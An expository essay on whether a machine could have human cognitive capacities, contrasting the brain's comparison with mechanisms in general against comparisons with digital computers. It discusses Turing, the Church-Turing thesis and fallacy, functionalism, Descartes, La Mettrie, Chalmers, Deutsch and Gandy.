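# Could a Machine Have Human Cognitive Capacities? Comparing the Brain with Mechanisms in General and with Particular Kinds of Machine

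## The question and the two comparisons behind it

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all ask whether a machine could have human cognitive capacities, such as remembering, reasoning or using language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Thomas Hobbes speculated in the seventeenth century that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitably organised physical mechanism could perform. Alan Turing gave the idea a mathematical basis in 1936 with his account of an idealised computing machine. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that networks of neurons carry out computations of that sort, and engineers finished the first programmable, electronic, general-purpose digital computer in 1945. Since then, people in this debate have often said "machine" when they meant "computer", which has caused some of the confusion in it.

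The statements "some machine could do what a brain does" and "a digital computer could not do what a brain does" are compatible, although they sound opposed. A person can believe both, just as they can believe that some vehicle can cross the Atlantic and that a bicycle cannot.

The first statement rests on a general comparison between the brain's components and reliable mechanisms of any kind, including kinds that nobody has built yet. If some such mechanism could do whatever each component does, and if the brain's abilities come from its components and their arrangement, then enough mechanisms in the same arrangement should have those abilities too. The second statement rests on a specific comparison between the brain and one kind of machine, such as a stored-program digital computer (one that keeps its instructions in memory along with its data) or a trained neural network (a web of simple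 units whose connection strengths have changed with training). Turing argued in 1951 that a digital computer is enough, while Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), held that only a machine could think but that running a program never suffices.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1982) drew much the same line in *The Foundations of Psychology*. He gave artificial intelligence the task of finding the human-like minds that Turing-equivalent machines could realise, and left to cognitive science the wider range that any physical system could realise. The philosopher Tim Crane, in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, treats the general comparison as the more important one. For him, the essential claim is that the mind is a causal mechanism with effects in behaviour, and computation is "detail".

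### Capacity, mechanism and reliability

A cognitive capacity is an ability such as remembering, reasoning, planning, perceiving or using language. A single performance doesn't reliably show whether someone or something has the ability. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed judging machines by typed conversation. In one of its sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the unseen player pauses for about half a minute and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721, but this mistake doesn't show that the player cannot add. Similarly, a parrot that says "four" after hearing "two plus two" gives the right answer without being able to add.

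Here, a mechanism is a set of organised parts whose regular interactions produce what the whole does. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a similar definition for use in biology. Many philosophers of science now prefer a looser one. The "minimal" definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) leaves out regularity, to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing brains with machines, because any proposal to build a mind relies on parts that work repeatedly. The word "organised" excludes mere heaps. The weight of a pile of gears is just the sum of the gears' weights, whereas a clock's ability to keep time depends on how its gears are arranged. A mechanism doesn't need a maker; the greenhouse effect, for example, is a mechanism whose parts are the sun, the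 Earth and the gases of the atmosphere.

A part or mechanism is reliable if it responds to the same conditions either in the same way or with stable probabilities and a known error rate. A fair die is therefore reliable, although nobody can predict the next throw. Doyle suggests that machines stayed simple for most of history in large part because their parts were unreliable. An inventor who joined several unreliable devices could expect the result to fail, so successful inventions had few parts.

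### Three senses of "machine"

In everyday speech, a machine is something manufactured. Turing tried to define this sense exactly, but gave up because he wanted to allow every engineering technique while excluding people born in the usual way, and he saw that these aims conflict. If a team of biologists reared a complete human being from a single skin cell, they would have used a remarkable technique, but we would hardly say they had built a thinking machine. He settled for digital computers, partly because they had prompted the interest in the question.

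People also use "machine" for any arrangement of parts that works by the laws of nature, no matter who or what arranged them. If the brain works by those laws, it is already a machine in this sense. The answer to "could a machine think?" is then trivially yes, which doesn't help an engineer.

A Turing machine, by contrast, is an abstract device from mathematical logic, where "mechanical" has a technical meaning. Logicians call a method mechanical, or effective, when it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, and requires only pencil, paper and patience from the person who carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that this is a term of art. A proof that a problem has no mechanical solution is a result about rule-following with symbols, and it leaves open whether some physical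 device could solve the problem by other means.

### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and can send one on in response. Its inputs arrive mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, where chemicals from neighbouring cells open channels in the membrane and let charged atoms through. Some inputs raise the voltage across the membrane and others hold it down. The cell in effect adds them together, and how much each one counts depends on where and when it arrives. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside. If the inputs raise the voltage to a threshold, perhaps 15 millivolts higher, further channels open rapidly, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. This is called a spike, or action potential. It travels along a fibre called the axon at roughly constant size, so a stronger input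 produces more spikes, or earlier ones, rather than bigger ones. At the far end is the synapse, the junction with the next cell, where the spike typically triggers the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength and change with use, and neuroscientists think those changes are a large part of learning.

In this sketch, a neuron is a threshold device with adjustable inputs. McCulloch and Pitts idealised it in roughly this way, though the inputs in their model were not adjustable. Real neurons do a good deal more, and much of the argument over the general comparison is about whether those other functions matter.

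### Turing machines and universality

A Turing machine has a tape, a head and a finite table of rules. The tape is a row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. The head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine with two working states can determine whether the number of strokes in a row is odd or even. It starts at the left end of the row in the state "even". At each stroke it switches to the other state and moves one square to the right. When it reaches a blank, it writes 0 if its state is "even" or 1 if its state is "odd", and halts.

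According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every calculation for which there is an effective method. (Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently.) Turing also showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds a coded description of another machine's table, which it follows step by step. Today we would call that description a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), digital computers are universal in this sense until they run out of time or memory, whereas the ideal machine's tape never runs out.

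A universal Turing machine cannot compute every function. Each Turing machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so all the machines can be put in a numbered list. The functions from whole numbers to whole numbers form a larger infinity that no such list could hold, so most of them have no Turing machine that computes them.

Universality connects the two comparisons. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any "discrete-state machine", a machine that jumps between a finite number of clearly separate states, once somebody supplies the table of its behaviour. If the brain were such a machine, some digital computer could in principle match what it does, so the comparison with mechanisms in general would also support the comparison with digital computers. But Turing granted that strictly speaking no discrete-state machines exist, since everything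 really moves continuously. Treating a light switch as either on or off is a convenient fiction, and how convenient it is to treat the brain the same way needs a separate argument.

People have often skipped that argument. Jack Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, complains that cognitive scientists and philosophers credit Turing with a principle he never stated, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines what Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. People commit it when they reason that because the mind is a mechanism and the Church–Turing thesis is true, the mind must be a computer, or at least something a Turing machine could simulate. They assume that if the brain is comparable to mechanisms in general, it must also be comparable to this particular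 kind.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from a good computer model alone that the brain is a computer. Scientists run computer models of rivers and planetary systems without supposing that those systems compute.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalism is the view that a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, is the state it is because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Doyle illustrates this with a machine that sells a soda for ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. The machine needs two states, S0 and S5. In S0, a dime releases a soda and leaves the machine in S0, while a nickel releases nothing and moves it to S5. In S5, either coin releases a soda and returns the machine to S0, and a dime also releases a nickel in change. Being in S5 consists entirely in responding to coins and changing state in this way. A lever, a relay, or a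 clerk who remembers that the customer has paid five cents could fill this role. Functionalists hold that beliefs and desires are also defined by what they do, but that describing one would take vastly longer and would involve mentioning the other beliefs and desires with which it combines.

Multiple realizability is the claim that the same mental state or capacity can occur in physically different systems. Doyle reports an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that uses money as a comparison, since many kinds of object can serve as money and no physical law picks them out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example closer to the brain. If the brain computes with the rate and timing of spikes, silicon chips with the right organisation could perform the same computation. Some critics, including the philosopher Rosa Cao, doubt that minds are in fact multiply realizable. The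 claim is also weaker than people sometimes think, because it requires only that several materials can do a job, not that any material can. Coins, notes and ledger entries all work as money, for example, but ice cubes would not work for long.

A functionalist also has to decide on the grain, or how detailed a description of the brain a machine must match. Matching behaviour might be enough, or the machine might have to follow the same algorithm, match the brain neuron by neuron or molecule by molecule, or include something like a living body. Two people who call themselves functionalists can disagree about nearly every actual machine if one requires a match in behaviour and the other a match in molecules.

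### Possible, feasible, conscious

Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, however much time, energy or material it would take. It is feasible if people could achieve it with the time, energy, materials and knowledge available to them. Even a simple task can be possible in principle but far from feasible. A clerk with a truth table can in principle test whether any formula of elementary logic is true in all cases, but each additional variable doubles the number of rows, and a formula with thirty variables needs more than a billion. Turing said explicitly that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then in use. An earlier example of an imagined computer was the mechanical digital computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century. Babbage never completed it, but according to Turing he had all the essential ideas.

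Having a capacity is also different from being conscious. Following Thomas Nagel, philosophers call a creature conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature. There is something it is like to taste vanilla ice cream, to use one of Crane's examples, but nothing it is like to have high blood pressure. Searle (2002) points out that he and a digital computer can carry out the same algorithm for long division, but only he does it consciously. The question here is about capacities, so consciousness matters only where someone claims that a capacity depends on it, for instance by holding that nothing without experience could really understand a sentence.

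### What follows from each answer

| Comparison | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Open either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: could reliable mechanisms do everything that the brain's components do? | Some machine of some kind could have the brain's capacities | At least one component does something that no reliable mechanism could do, so a part-for-part copy would fall short | Which machine to build, whether it is feasible, whether it would be conscious |
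| Specific: could this kind of machine have the capacity? | This kind is enough for that capacity | This kind is not enough, and other kinds remain candidates | Whether the brain works in the same way, whether the machine is feasible, whether it would be conscious |

A no for digital computers does not rule out quantum computers, analog computers (which work with continuously varying quantities), or devices that engineers might grow from living cells. Even if the answer for mechanisms in general is yes, we would still not know which machine to build. A no in the general row would mean only that nobody could match some component of the brain. A machine might still have a given capacity by working differently from the brain, just as a chess program plays well without containing anything that does a neuron's job. The no would extend to every machine built of reliable mechanisms only if the capacity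 itself depended on the unmatched component.

The answer in the specific row can depend on the kind of machine and on the capacity. Some kinds of machine include others. For example, a language model is a program that runs on a digital computer, so if language models can plan, digital computers can too. If language models cannot plan, a digital computer running a different program still might.

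## The case from mechanisms in general

The general comparison supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human cognitive capacities depend on the brain, meaning what its parts do and how they connect.
2. The brain's parts behave lawfully, so they are reliable even where chance plays a role.
3. Whatever a lawful part contributes to those capacities, some other reliable mechanism could contribute.
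4. So some machine could have those capacities.

The first premise allows that a brain also needs a body and a world to learn from. It excludes only a further ingredient, such as an immaterial soul, that does part of the thinking. The second premise doesn't imply that anyone can predict what a brain will do. The conditions a part responds to include its own internal state, so a synapse that has strengthened with use can respond differently than it did last week without breaking any law. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby noted in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that many people denied that a determinate machine could reorganise itself, although there was much evidence that the nervous system is determinate and does reorganise itself.

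The third premise is the weakest. Biology and physics strongly support the first two, but the third is about mechanisms that mostly haven't been built. It also doesn't follow from the second, because a thing can be lawful and still have no substitute. Carbon-14 atoms, for example, decay with stable probabilities, which lets archaeologists use them to date old bones. The method needs an atom that living things absorb as carbon and that decays over thousands of years, and no other atom does both. Some part of the brain may also have no substitute. But the premise doesn't require a perfect copy. A replacement for a neuron can have a different weight and colour, as long as it makes the same contribution to remembering, reasoning and so on. Much of the disagreement about the premise is over which contributions a replacement must make.

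### Descartes and La Mettrie

The argument predates the discovery of the neuron. Descartes accepted much of it in *Discourse on the Method* (1637) but rejected its conclusion. In Part V (in English at IntraText), he describes the human body as a machine made by God and says that we could not tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one. A mechanical human, however, would fail two tests. First, it might utter words when touched, and even cry out that it was hurt, but it could never arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others.

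Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. No machine could therefore contain enough organs to deal with everything that happens in a life. He called this "morally impossible", which at the time meant that nobody need seriously expect it, not that it was a contradiction. He also denied that animals fail to speak only because they have the wrong organs. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but don't speak as if they understood them, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs.

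Conversational programs now give apt replies to much of what people type, which weakens Descartes's first test, but his reason for it still deserves an answer. He assumed that a mechanism needs a new arrangement of parts for every new kind of action. A universal Turing machine is a counterexample, since changing the description on its tape changes its task without changing its rules. The argument from the number of organs therefore fails. This doesn't show that any machine has reason, and Descartes had a second ground for denying that one could. He held that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must create it expressly, which amounts to rejecting the first premise.

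A little over a century later, the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie replied in *Man a Machine* that the soul is just the organisation of the brain and body. His evidence was mostly medical. Opium changes what a person wants, coffee clears the head, and thought stops during a stroke. Some of the evidence was poor even for its time, such as his claim that undercooked meat made the English savage, but any doctor could check much of it. He argued that if every mental faculty varies with the state of the body, then the faculties apparently just are that bodily organisation, and the soul is "an enlightened machine".

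La Mettrie praised Descartes for showing that animals are machines, and suggested that Descartes had proposed a separate soul only as a ruse to make this acceptable to theologians. For La Mettrie, people differ from animals by "a few more wheels, a few more springs". The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical duck and flute player, and the flute player had taken more skill. La Mettrie thought a mechanical man that could talk would take even more, but that people should no longer regard it as impossible.

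This is close to the modern argument, but the third premise is missing. La Mettrie's cases show that thinking depends on bodily organs, but not that wheels and springs could do what those organs do, and he admits that he has no idea how matter comes to feel. He also has no real answer to the argument from the number of organs. He says that a talking man would need more parts than a flute player, but Descartes could have accepted that and still asked how many more.

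### What counts as a machine

Ashby (1956) later supplied a more exact idea of a machine in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which explains the new science of control and communication in animals and machines. He said this science studies ways of behaving rather than things, so it matters that the behaviour is regular, but the material is irrelevant. For example, a regular to-and-fro motion is the same behaviour whether it occurs in a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit.

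The study guide *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes* gives his definition of a determinate machine as something that behaves like a "closed single-valued transformation". British traffic lights are a simple example. They go from red to red and amber together, then to green, then to amber, and back to red. The sequence is single-valued because each state has exactly one successor, and closed because every successor is one of the four states. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine* quotes a shorter version from 1961, in which a machine is any system whose present state determines its next one. A neuron or a clock can also fit this definition if its state is described in enough detail. Parts that involve chance need a looser version, in which each state determines the probabilities of the possible next states.

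In these terms, the third premise is that something else could go through the same pattern of states as a neuron. Ashby's definition makes this easy to believe but can't establish it. His subject was "all possible machines", including some that nobody has made and even some that would break the ordinary laws of physics, and he compared them with the massless springs in physics textbooks. We can always write down a table of states, but whether anything other than a neuron could follow it, at the right speed and in contact with the right neighbours, depends on the physical world.

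Many people reject the argument because they don't feel like machines. In *Are People Machines?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky replies that claiming to know how the mind works because you think is like claiming to know how an engine works because you drive a car. He also thinks the word "machine" is out of date, because it makes people think of pulleys, typewriters or early computers with a few thousand parts, whereas a brain has billions of cells, each connected to many thousands of others. He compares judging the future of machines by present ones to a Martian visiting Earth a billion years ago and judging the future of life from clumps of cells that could not yet crawl. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the simplicity of familiar machines, but it is not evidence that some machine can do what a brain does, and Minsky himself says that rhetoric won't settle the matter.

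### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a modern version. He uses "machine" in the broad sense, for any system of law-governed parts, and he argues as follows:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.
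- So, absent defeaters, there will be such intelligence before long.

He uses "emulate" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce a person's behavior. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things like disasters or a decision not to go ahead. He supports the first premise by pointing out that every other organ of the body appears to be a machine. He supports the second by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so we can do the same for any machine made of them.

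This argument is stronger than the case from mechanisms in general in one way, because its conclusion is about what people will be able to do, not just what is possible in principle. The third premise of the general argument requires a counterpart to each part of the brain, while Chalmers needs only a simulation that is close enough overall. But he returns to the general comparison when he considers critics who doubt that the brain is a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that we might then build artificial systems that use those processes too, since nothing in his argument requires the resulting intelligence to be computational. That reply seems right, but it replaces the claim that simulation is enough with the claim that we could build something that works by the same physics.

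Other critics say an emulation might behave like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids that dispute here by measuring intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. Someone who thinks remembering or understanding involves more than such dispositions will therefore find his conclusion weaker than it sounds.

He also offers an argument from evolution, which doesn't depend on matching parts of the brain to parts of a machine. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should eventually be able to produce something comparable. If evolution worked mechanically and without extraordinary luck, its production of intelligence is a reason to think that other mechanical processes can produce it too. But everything intelligent that evolution has produced so far is made of living cells, so the argument provides no evidence about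 other materials.

### Holding a telephone number in mind

Suppose a woman looks up the number 496 0173 and keeps it in mind while she crosses the room to the telephone. Each digit has ten possible values. Four on-off elements have sixteen combinations, so four are enough for one digit and twenty-eight for all seven. The digit 6, for instance, could be represented as off, on, on, off.

Three neurons connected in a ring can form such an element. A spike in the first sets off the second, which sets off the third, which sets off the first again. If each step takes five milliseconds, the spike returns to the first neuron every fifteen milliseconds, by which time that neuron has recovered and can fire again. The element is on while a spike is circulating and off otherwise. An electronic memory circuit called a latch does the same job with two switches, each of which holds the other in the opposite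 position.

| Job | Ring of neurons | Latch |
|---|---|---|
| Store "on" | An incoming spike starts the circulation | A pulse flips the pair of switches |
| Keep it | The spike goes on round the ring | Each switch holds the other in place |
| Pass it on | A side branch carries a spike every fifteen milliseconds | An output wire carries a steady voltage |
| Erase it | Another neuron inhibits the ring | A second pulse flips the pair back |
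| Lose it by accident | One of the three neurons fails to fire | The power fails |

Because of the mismatch in the third row, a latch connected to living neurons would need a converter to turn its steady voltage into pulses and release the right chemical at each synapse. With that addition, twenty-eight latches could hold the number for as long as the woman needs it. So the third premise is true of this contribution, and keeping seven digits for half a minute doesn't seem to require anything found only in living tissue.

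The match doesn't show that the brain stores numbers in rings, but the ring is useful as a starting hypothesis even if it is wrong. Scientists argued about a similar idea at a 1949 meeting in Manchester, whose rough notes survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. One speaker described memory as current flowing round established circuits in the brain and contrasted this with the stores of electric charge in a computer. The zoologist J. Z. Young disagreed on clinical grounds. The mathematician Max Newman suggested starting anyway with an obviously wrong hypothesis, as the early atomists had done when they pictured atoms as billiard balls.

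The match also doesn't show that twenty-eight latches remember a telephone number as the woman does. She can recite it backwards, notice that it ends like her sister's, or decide not to ring. The latches would hold a date or a price in the same way, and so would rings of neurons in a dish. The rest of her capacity depends on the parts connected to the store, and each of those would need its own replacement.

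If she rings the number every day, she will soon stop looking it up, probably in part because some of her synapses have strengthened. The latch will be the same after a million uses. A designer who wanted the same effect would have to add it, perhaps with a counter that copies frequently used numbers into a permanent store. In practice, people would have to test the third premise this way, by finding another contribution and asking what else could make it.

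### The Manchester discussion of 1949

The meeting took place in the university's philosophy seminar on 27 October 1949. According to the notes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was willing to admit that the respiratory system is mechanical, but not that the mind is. Groups of neurons in the brainstem drive our breathing, so anyone who calls breathing mechanical has accepted that some neurons are parts of a mechanism, and must then explain how the neurons we think with are different. The difference might be in the cells themselves, in their arrangement or in something non-physical, but only a difference in arrangement would be consistent with all three premises. The notes don't record which one Jefferson had in mind.

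Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find out what program somebody had put into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

A box with 40 two-way switches has about 1.1 trillion internal states, and a tester who could examine a new state every second would need about 35,000 years to see them all. Yet someone who knew the wiring could describe the box on a sheet of paper. So an outsider's failure to specify a system is weak evidence that it has no specification.

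Polanyi was not persuaded. He said that to accept someone as a person is to accept that some of their functions are unspecified, and that the terms we use to describe a mind's operations do not specify the mind. Turing had shown that Polanyi's conclusion doesn't follow from our present ignorance, but not that a complete specification of the mind exists. However, the general argument doesn't require anyone to write one down. Earlier in the meeting, Turing had remarked that an engineer can "play about" with a machine until it gives the desired result without knowing why it works. Someone could build a machine with a human capacity in the same way. Polanyi's point would still matter, because without a specification it would be hard to check that the machine's capacity was the same as ours.

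### Three objections

Some people object that minds are not wholly physical. This threatens the argument only if the non-physical part affects what people do. If consciousness is non-physical but doesn't affect behaviour, a machine could still have every capacity that shows in behaviour. So the objector needs something like Descartes's view that the soul moves the body. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, but he sees little evidence for this one. He adds that people might be able to emulate or create even non-physical processes, though he grants that this isn't obvious, and he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

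The effects of opium and coffee don't settle the question either, because Descartes held that the soul is closely joined to the body, so he could expect drugs to disturb it. Evidence from inside the neurons is more relevant. If a soul steers the brain, some neurons should sometimes fire, or fail to fire, in ways their physical conditions don't explain. Nobody has established a case of this, although nobody has followed every neuron in a thinking brain either. If the soul's influence turned out to be regular, the dualist would have to explain why no other mechanism could supply the same influence.

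A second objection is that a system doesn't always keep working when all of its parts are replaced, even if it would keep working with any one of them replaced. A ship can sail with any one of its crew replaced by a trainee, because the others cover for the trainee's mistakes, but a ship crewed entirely by trainees may sink. Similarly, each part of a brain might be replaceable only while the rest of the original brain compensates.

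The reply is to read the third premise more strictly. The trainee doesn't really do the sailor's job, since other people do some of it. Suppose every substitute responds exactly as the original would to whatever reaches it. If all the substitutes also start in states that match the originals, their first outputs will match. Those outputs are the inputs for the next moment, so the next outputs will match too, and so on for as long as the outside world supplies the same conditions. If some parts involve chance, the probabilities will match rather than the individual outputs.

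This works only if the description of each part includes every way it affects the others. According to Doyle, when programmers combine separate pieces of software, the pieces can run without affecting each other except through their intended channels of communication. Nobody designed the brain to keep its parts separate in this way, and neurons share a blood supply and release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Ashby stressed that some systems are so interconnected that changing one factor immediately changes many others, and he gave the cerebral cortex as an example of a system too complex for older methods. Small errors in the substitutes could also build up. The objection doesn't defeat the argument, but it makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because a good substitute must match the side effects that matter as well as the obvious signals.

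Young told the Manchester meeting that memory seems to be stored in the whole brain rather than in any particular part. Distributed storage doesn't rule out replacing the parts one at a time, because each part can still make its own contribution. Young's work on the octopus fits this. After he removed one group of cells, the animal remembered a simple trick for five or six minutes instead of eight to ten days. The removed cells evidently helped keep the memory, even if they didn't contain all of it.

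The third objection is that the conclusion is trivial, since a brain that works by natural laws is already a machine in the broad sense. This is a fair objection to an argument that stops after the first two premises, although Descartes would have disputed even that much. The third premise adds the claim that a mechanism other than the original part could make the same contribution. This claim is not trivial, because someone can be certain that brains obey the laws of physics and still doubt that silicon, or anything else, could replace a neuron.

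How much the third premise adds depends on what counts as "other". If a neuron grown in a laboratory is another mechanism, the premise is very likely true, and the conclusion is that people could in principle assemble a brain from living cells. If the replacement must be electronic, the conclusion is much more interesting but the premise much less certain.

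## The case that a digital computer is enough

Turing thought that an electronic replacement would be enough, and that it need not resemble a brain inside. He explained why in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as a newspaper stunt. They tended to agree with Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Babbage's engine could not originate anything and could do whatever we knew how to order it to do. Turing accepted this as a description of how people were using computers, but not of how they could use them.

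### Turing's argument of 1951

He argued roughly as follows:

1. A digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results.
2. A brain is a sort of machine.
3. So a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

The first step relies on universality. We program the computer to work out what the other machine would print, and then print it. An example from Turing (1950) shows how little of the original machine the computer has to copy. A wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless somebody stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A computer can replace the wheel by storing a single number, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 each second while the lever is off, and returns to 0 after 2. The computer reports "lamp on" whenever the number is 2, as it is after 101 seconds if nobody has touched the lever.

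The second step comes from the general comparison and uses "machine" in the broad sense, while the first step is about a much narrower class. Turing himself said that a computer will not replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope, all of which are machines. A brain could therefore be a machine that no computer can replace. To get from mechanisms in general to digital computers, the argument needs the further premise that the brain, or whatever part of its work a given capacity depends on, belongs to the narrower class.

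Turing saw this and listed several assumptions that he thought people could reasonably challenge. One is that the brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. Calculating where a bulldozer would push a heap of earth doesn't move the earth. But the brain mainly receives signals and sends out others, which a computer with suitable converters can also do. The brain also does some bulldozer-like work, such as releasing hormones into the blood, but a computer could control a pump to do that.

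Turing also assumed that calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such predictions impossible even in theory. Turing mentioned this objection but did not answer it directly.

Finally, the computer would need enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. In 1950 he put that computer's storage at about 165,000 binary digits, and a hundred times that is roughly two megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or more than 5,000 for each binary digit in those two megabytes, so the guess was far too low if the program has to keep track of every neuron. But the argument in principle requires only that some finite amount of storage be enough.

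The computer would have to be larger but not more complicated, because the complexity goes into the program. Turing compared this to writing an autobiography, where a man who has led an eventful life needs more paper than a man who hasn't and has to think harder about what to write. Someone on a desert island who wants to write about family life on Mars has neither the paper nor any idea what to write. Turing thought that anyone who wanted to program a computer to behave like a brain was in much the same position. He called our ignorance of how to write such a program the wisest ground for criticising talk of electronic brains, though he expected that somebody would eventually find one.

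Turing's talk also contains a small slip. He says that a computer imitating a brain "will also be a brain", and in the next sentence that it will "behave like a brain". His argument supports only the second claim. The first also requires that an imitation by calculation keep whatever makes something a brain. Such imitations don't always keep what matters, since a simulated bulldozer can't move earth.

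### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves out

People who commit the Church–Turing fallacy try to fill this gap with the Church–Turing thesis. Even Searle did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1992 that it follows "trivially" from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations.

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish that a digital computer can do everything a brain can, because it covers only what a person can calculate by rote. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations, and Turing's machine was an idealised model of that person at work. According to *An abstract model for parallel computations*, Turing traced the restrictions on such a machine back to the limits of human memory. Those limits are not evidence about what a neuron, or another physical system such as a waterfall, can do.

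The main evidence for the thesis is that Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways, yet their definitions picked out exactly the same functions. These definitions were all meant to capture rule-following by people, so their agreement is evidence only about that. It doesn't support the broader conclusion drawn by Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, that every attempt to define mechanism in general leads to the same set of functions.

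A machine that computes more than an ordinary Turing machine is logically possible. A Turing machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether some ordinary Turing machine ever halts, it could write 0, imitate that machine step by step, and change the 0 to 1 if the machine halted. After two seconds it would have the correct answer, which no ordinary Turing machine can give in every case. We can't build the accelerating machine because its head would soon have to move faster than light, but that limit comes from physics, not from the Church-Turing thesis.

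So Turing's argument depends on a claim about the physical world. He seems to have understood this, since he presented predictability by calculation as a separate assumption and didn't try to derive it from his 1936 work.

### Deutsch's physical principle

Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computing machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, including any object that people could experiment on. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the machine functionally indistinguishable from the system. Where chance is involved, each possible result must have the same probability in the machine as in the system.

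A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps that are never shorter than some minimum length, and if it meets three conditions at every step:

- Only a finite part of the machine moves.
- What that part does depends only on the state of a finite part.
- A finite statement of the rule is possible.

The accelerating machine fails because its steps have no minimum length.

Deutsch argued that his principle is empirical. We can build calculators only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply, and neither mathematics nor logic guarantees that. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but we would have to abandon it if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

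The universal machine in Deutsch's principle cannot be an ordinary digital computer. In classical physics, quantities such as position and voltage vary continuously, and a Turing machine, which works with separate symbols, cannot match them perfectly. Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer instead. Even if he is right about every physical system, it follows only that a quantum computer could perfectly simulate a brain.

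A weaker claim would be enough for digital computers. The encyclopedia uses the name "Deutsch-Wolfram thesis", partly after the physicist Stephen Wolfram, for the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Nobody knows whether this is true. The mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics could violate the thesis even though its starting conditions were computable, but whether those conditions can occur in nature is an open question. Turing's argument requires the thesis to hold only for brains, not for every wave.

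### Gandy's conditions

Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, tried in 1980 to prove something about a narrower class. He began with what he called Thesis M, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a machine can calculate, and then restricted it to mechanical devices that are discrete and deterministic. He laid down four principles for such devices:

- Each state has a finite description, from which the next state follows.
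- The description has a limited number of layers of parts within parts.
- The machine's states can be assembled, in only one way, from a limited number of types of basic part.
- Each change depends only on the immediate surroundings of the parts that change.

Gandy justified the last of his four conditions on physical grounds, since signals have a maximum speed and parts have a minimum size. He then proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies all four.

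His proof covers machines in which many parts act at once, as neurons do. A Turing machine does one thing at a time, but it can keep a record of the whole device, work out each part's next state from the old states of its neighbours, and replace the old record only after it has done this for every part. Because there are a finite number of types of part and each part responds only to its surroundings, a finite table of rules covers every case.

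| What Gandy's argument assumes | Does a brain satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Separate, definite states | Doubtful. Spikes are nearly all-or-nothing, but voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly |
| No chance | Doubtful. At many synapses, an arriving spike releases the chemical only some of the time |
| Parts that change in step | No. Neurons have no common clock |
| A limited number of types of basic part | Yes for atoms, less clearly for neurons, which vary in shape and connections |
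| Only local influences | Very likely. Even drifting chemicals and electric fields take time to spread |

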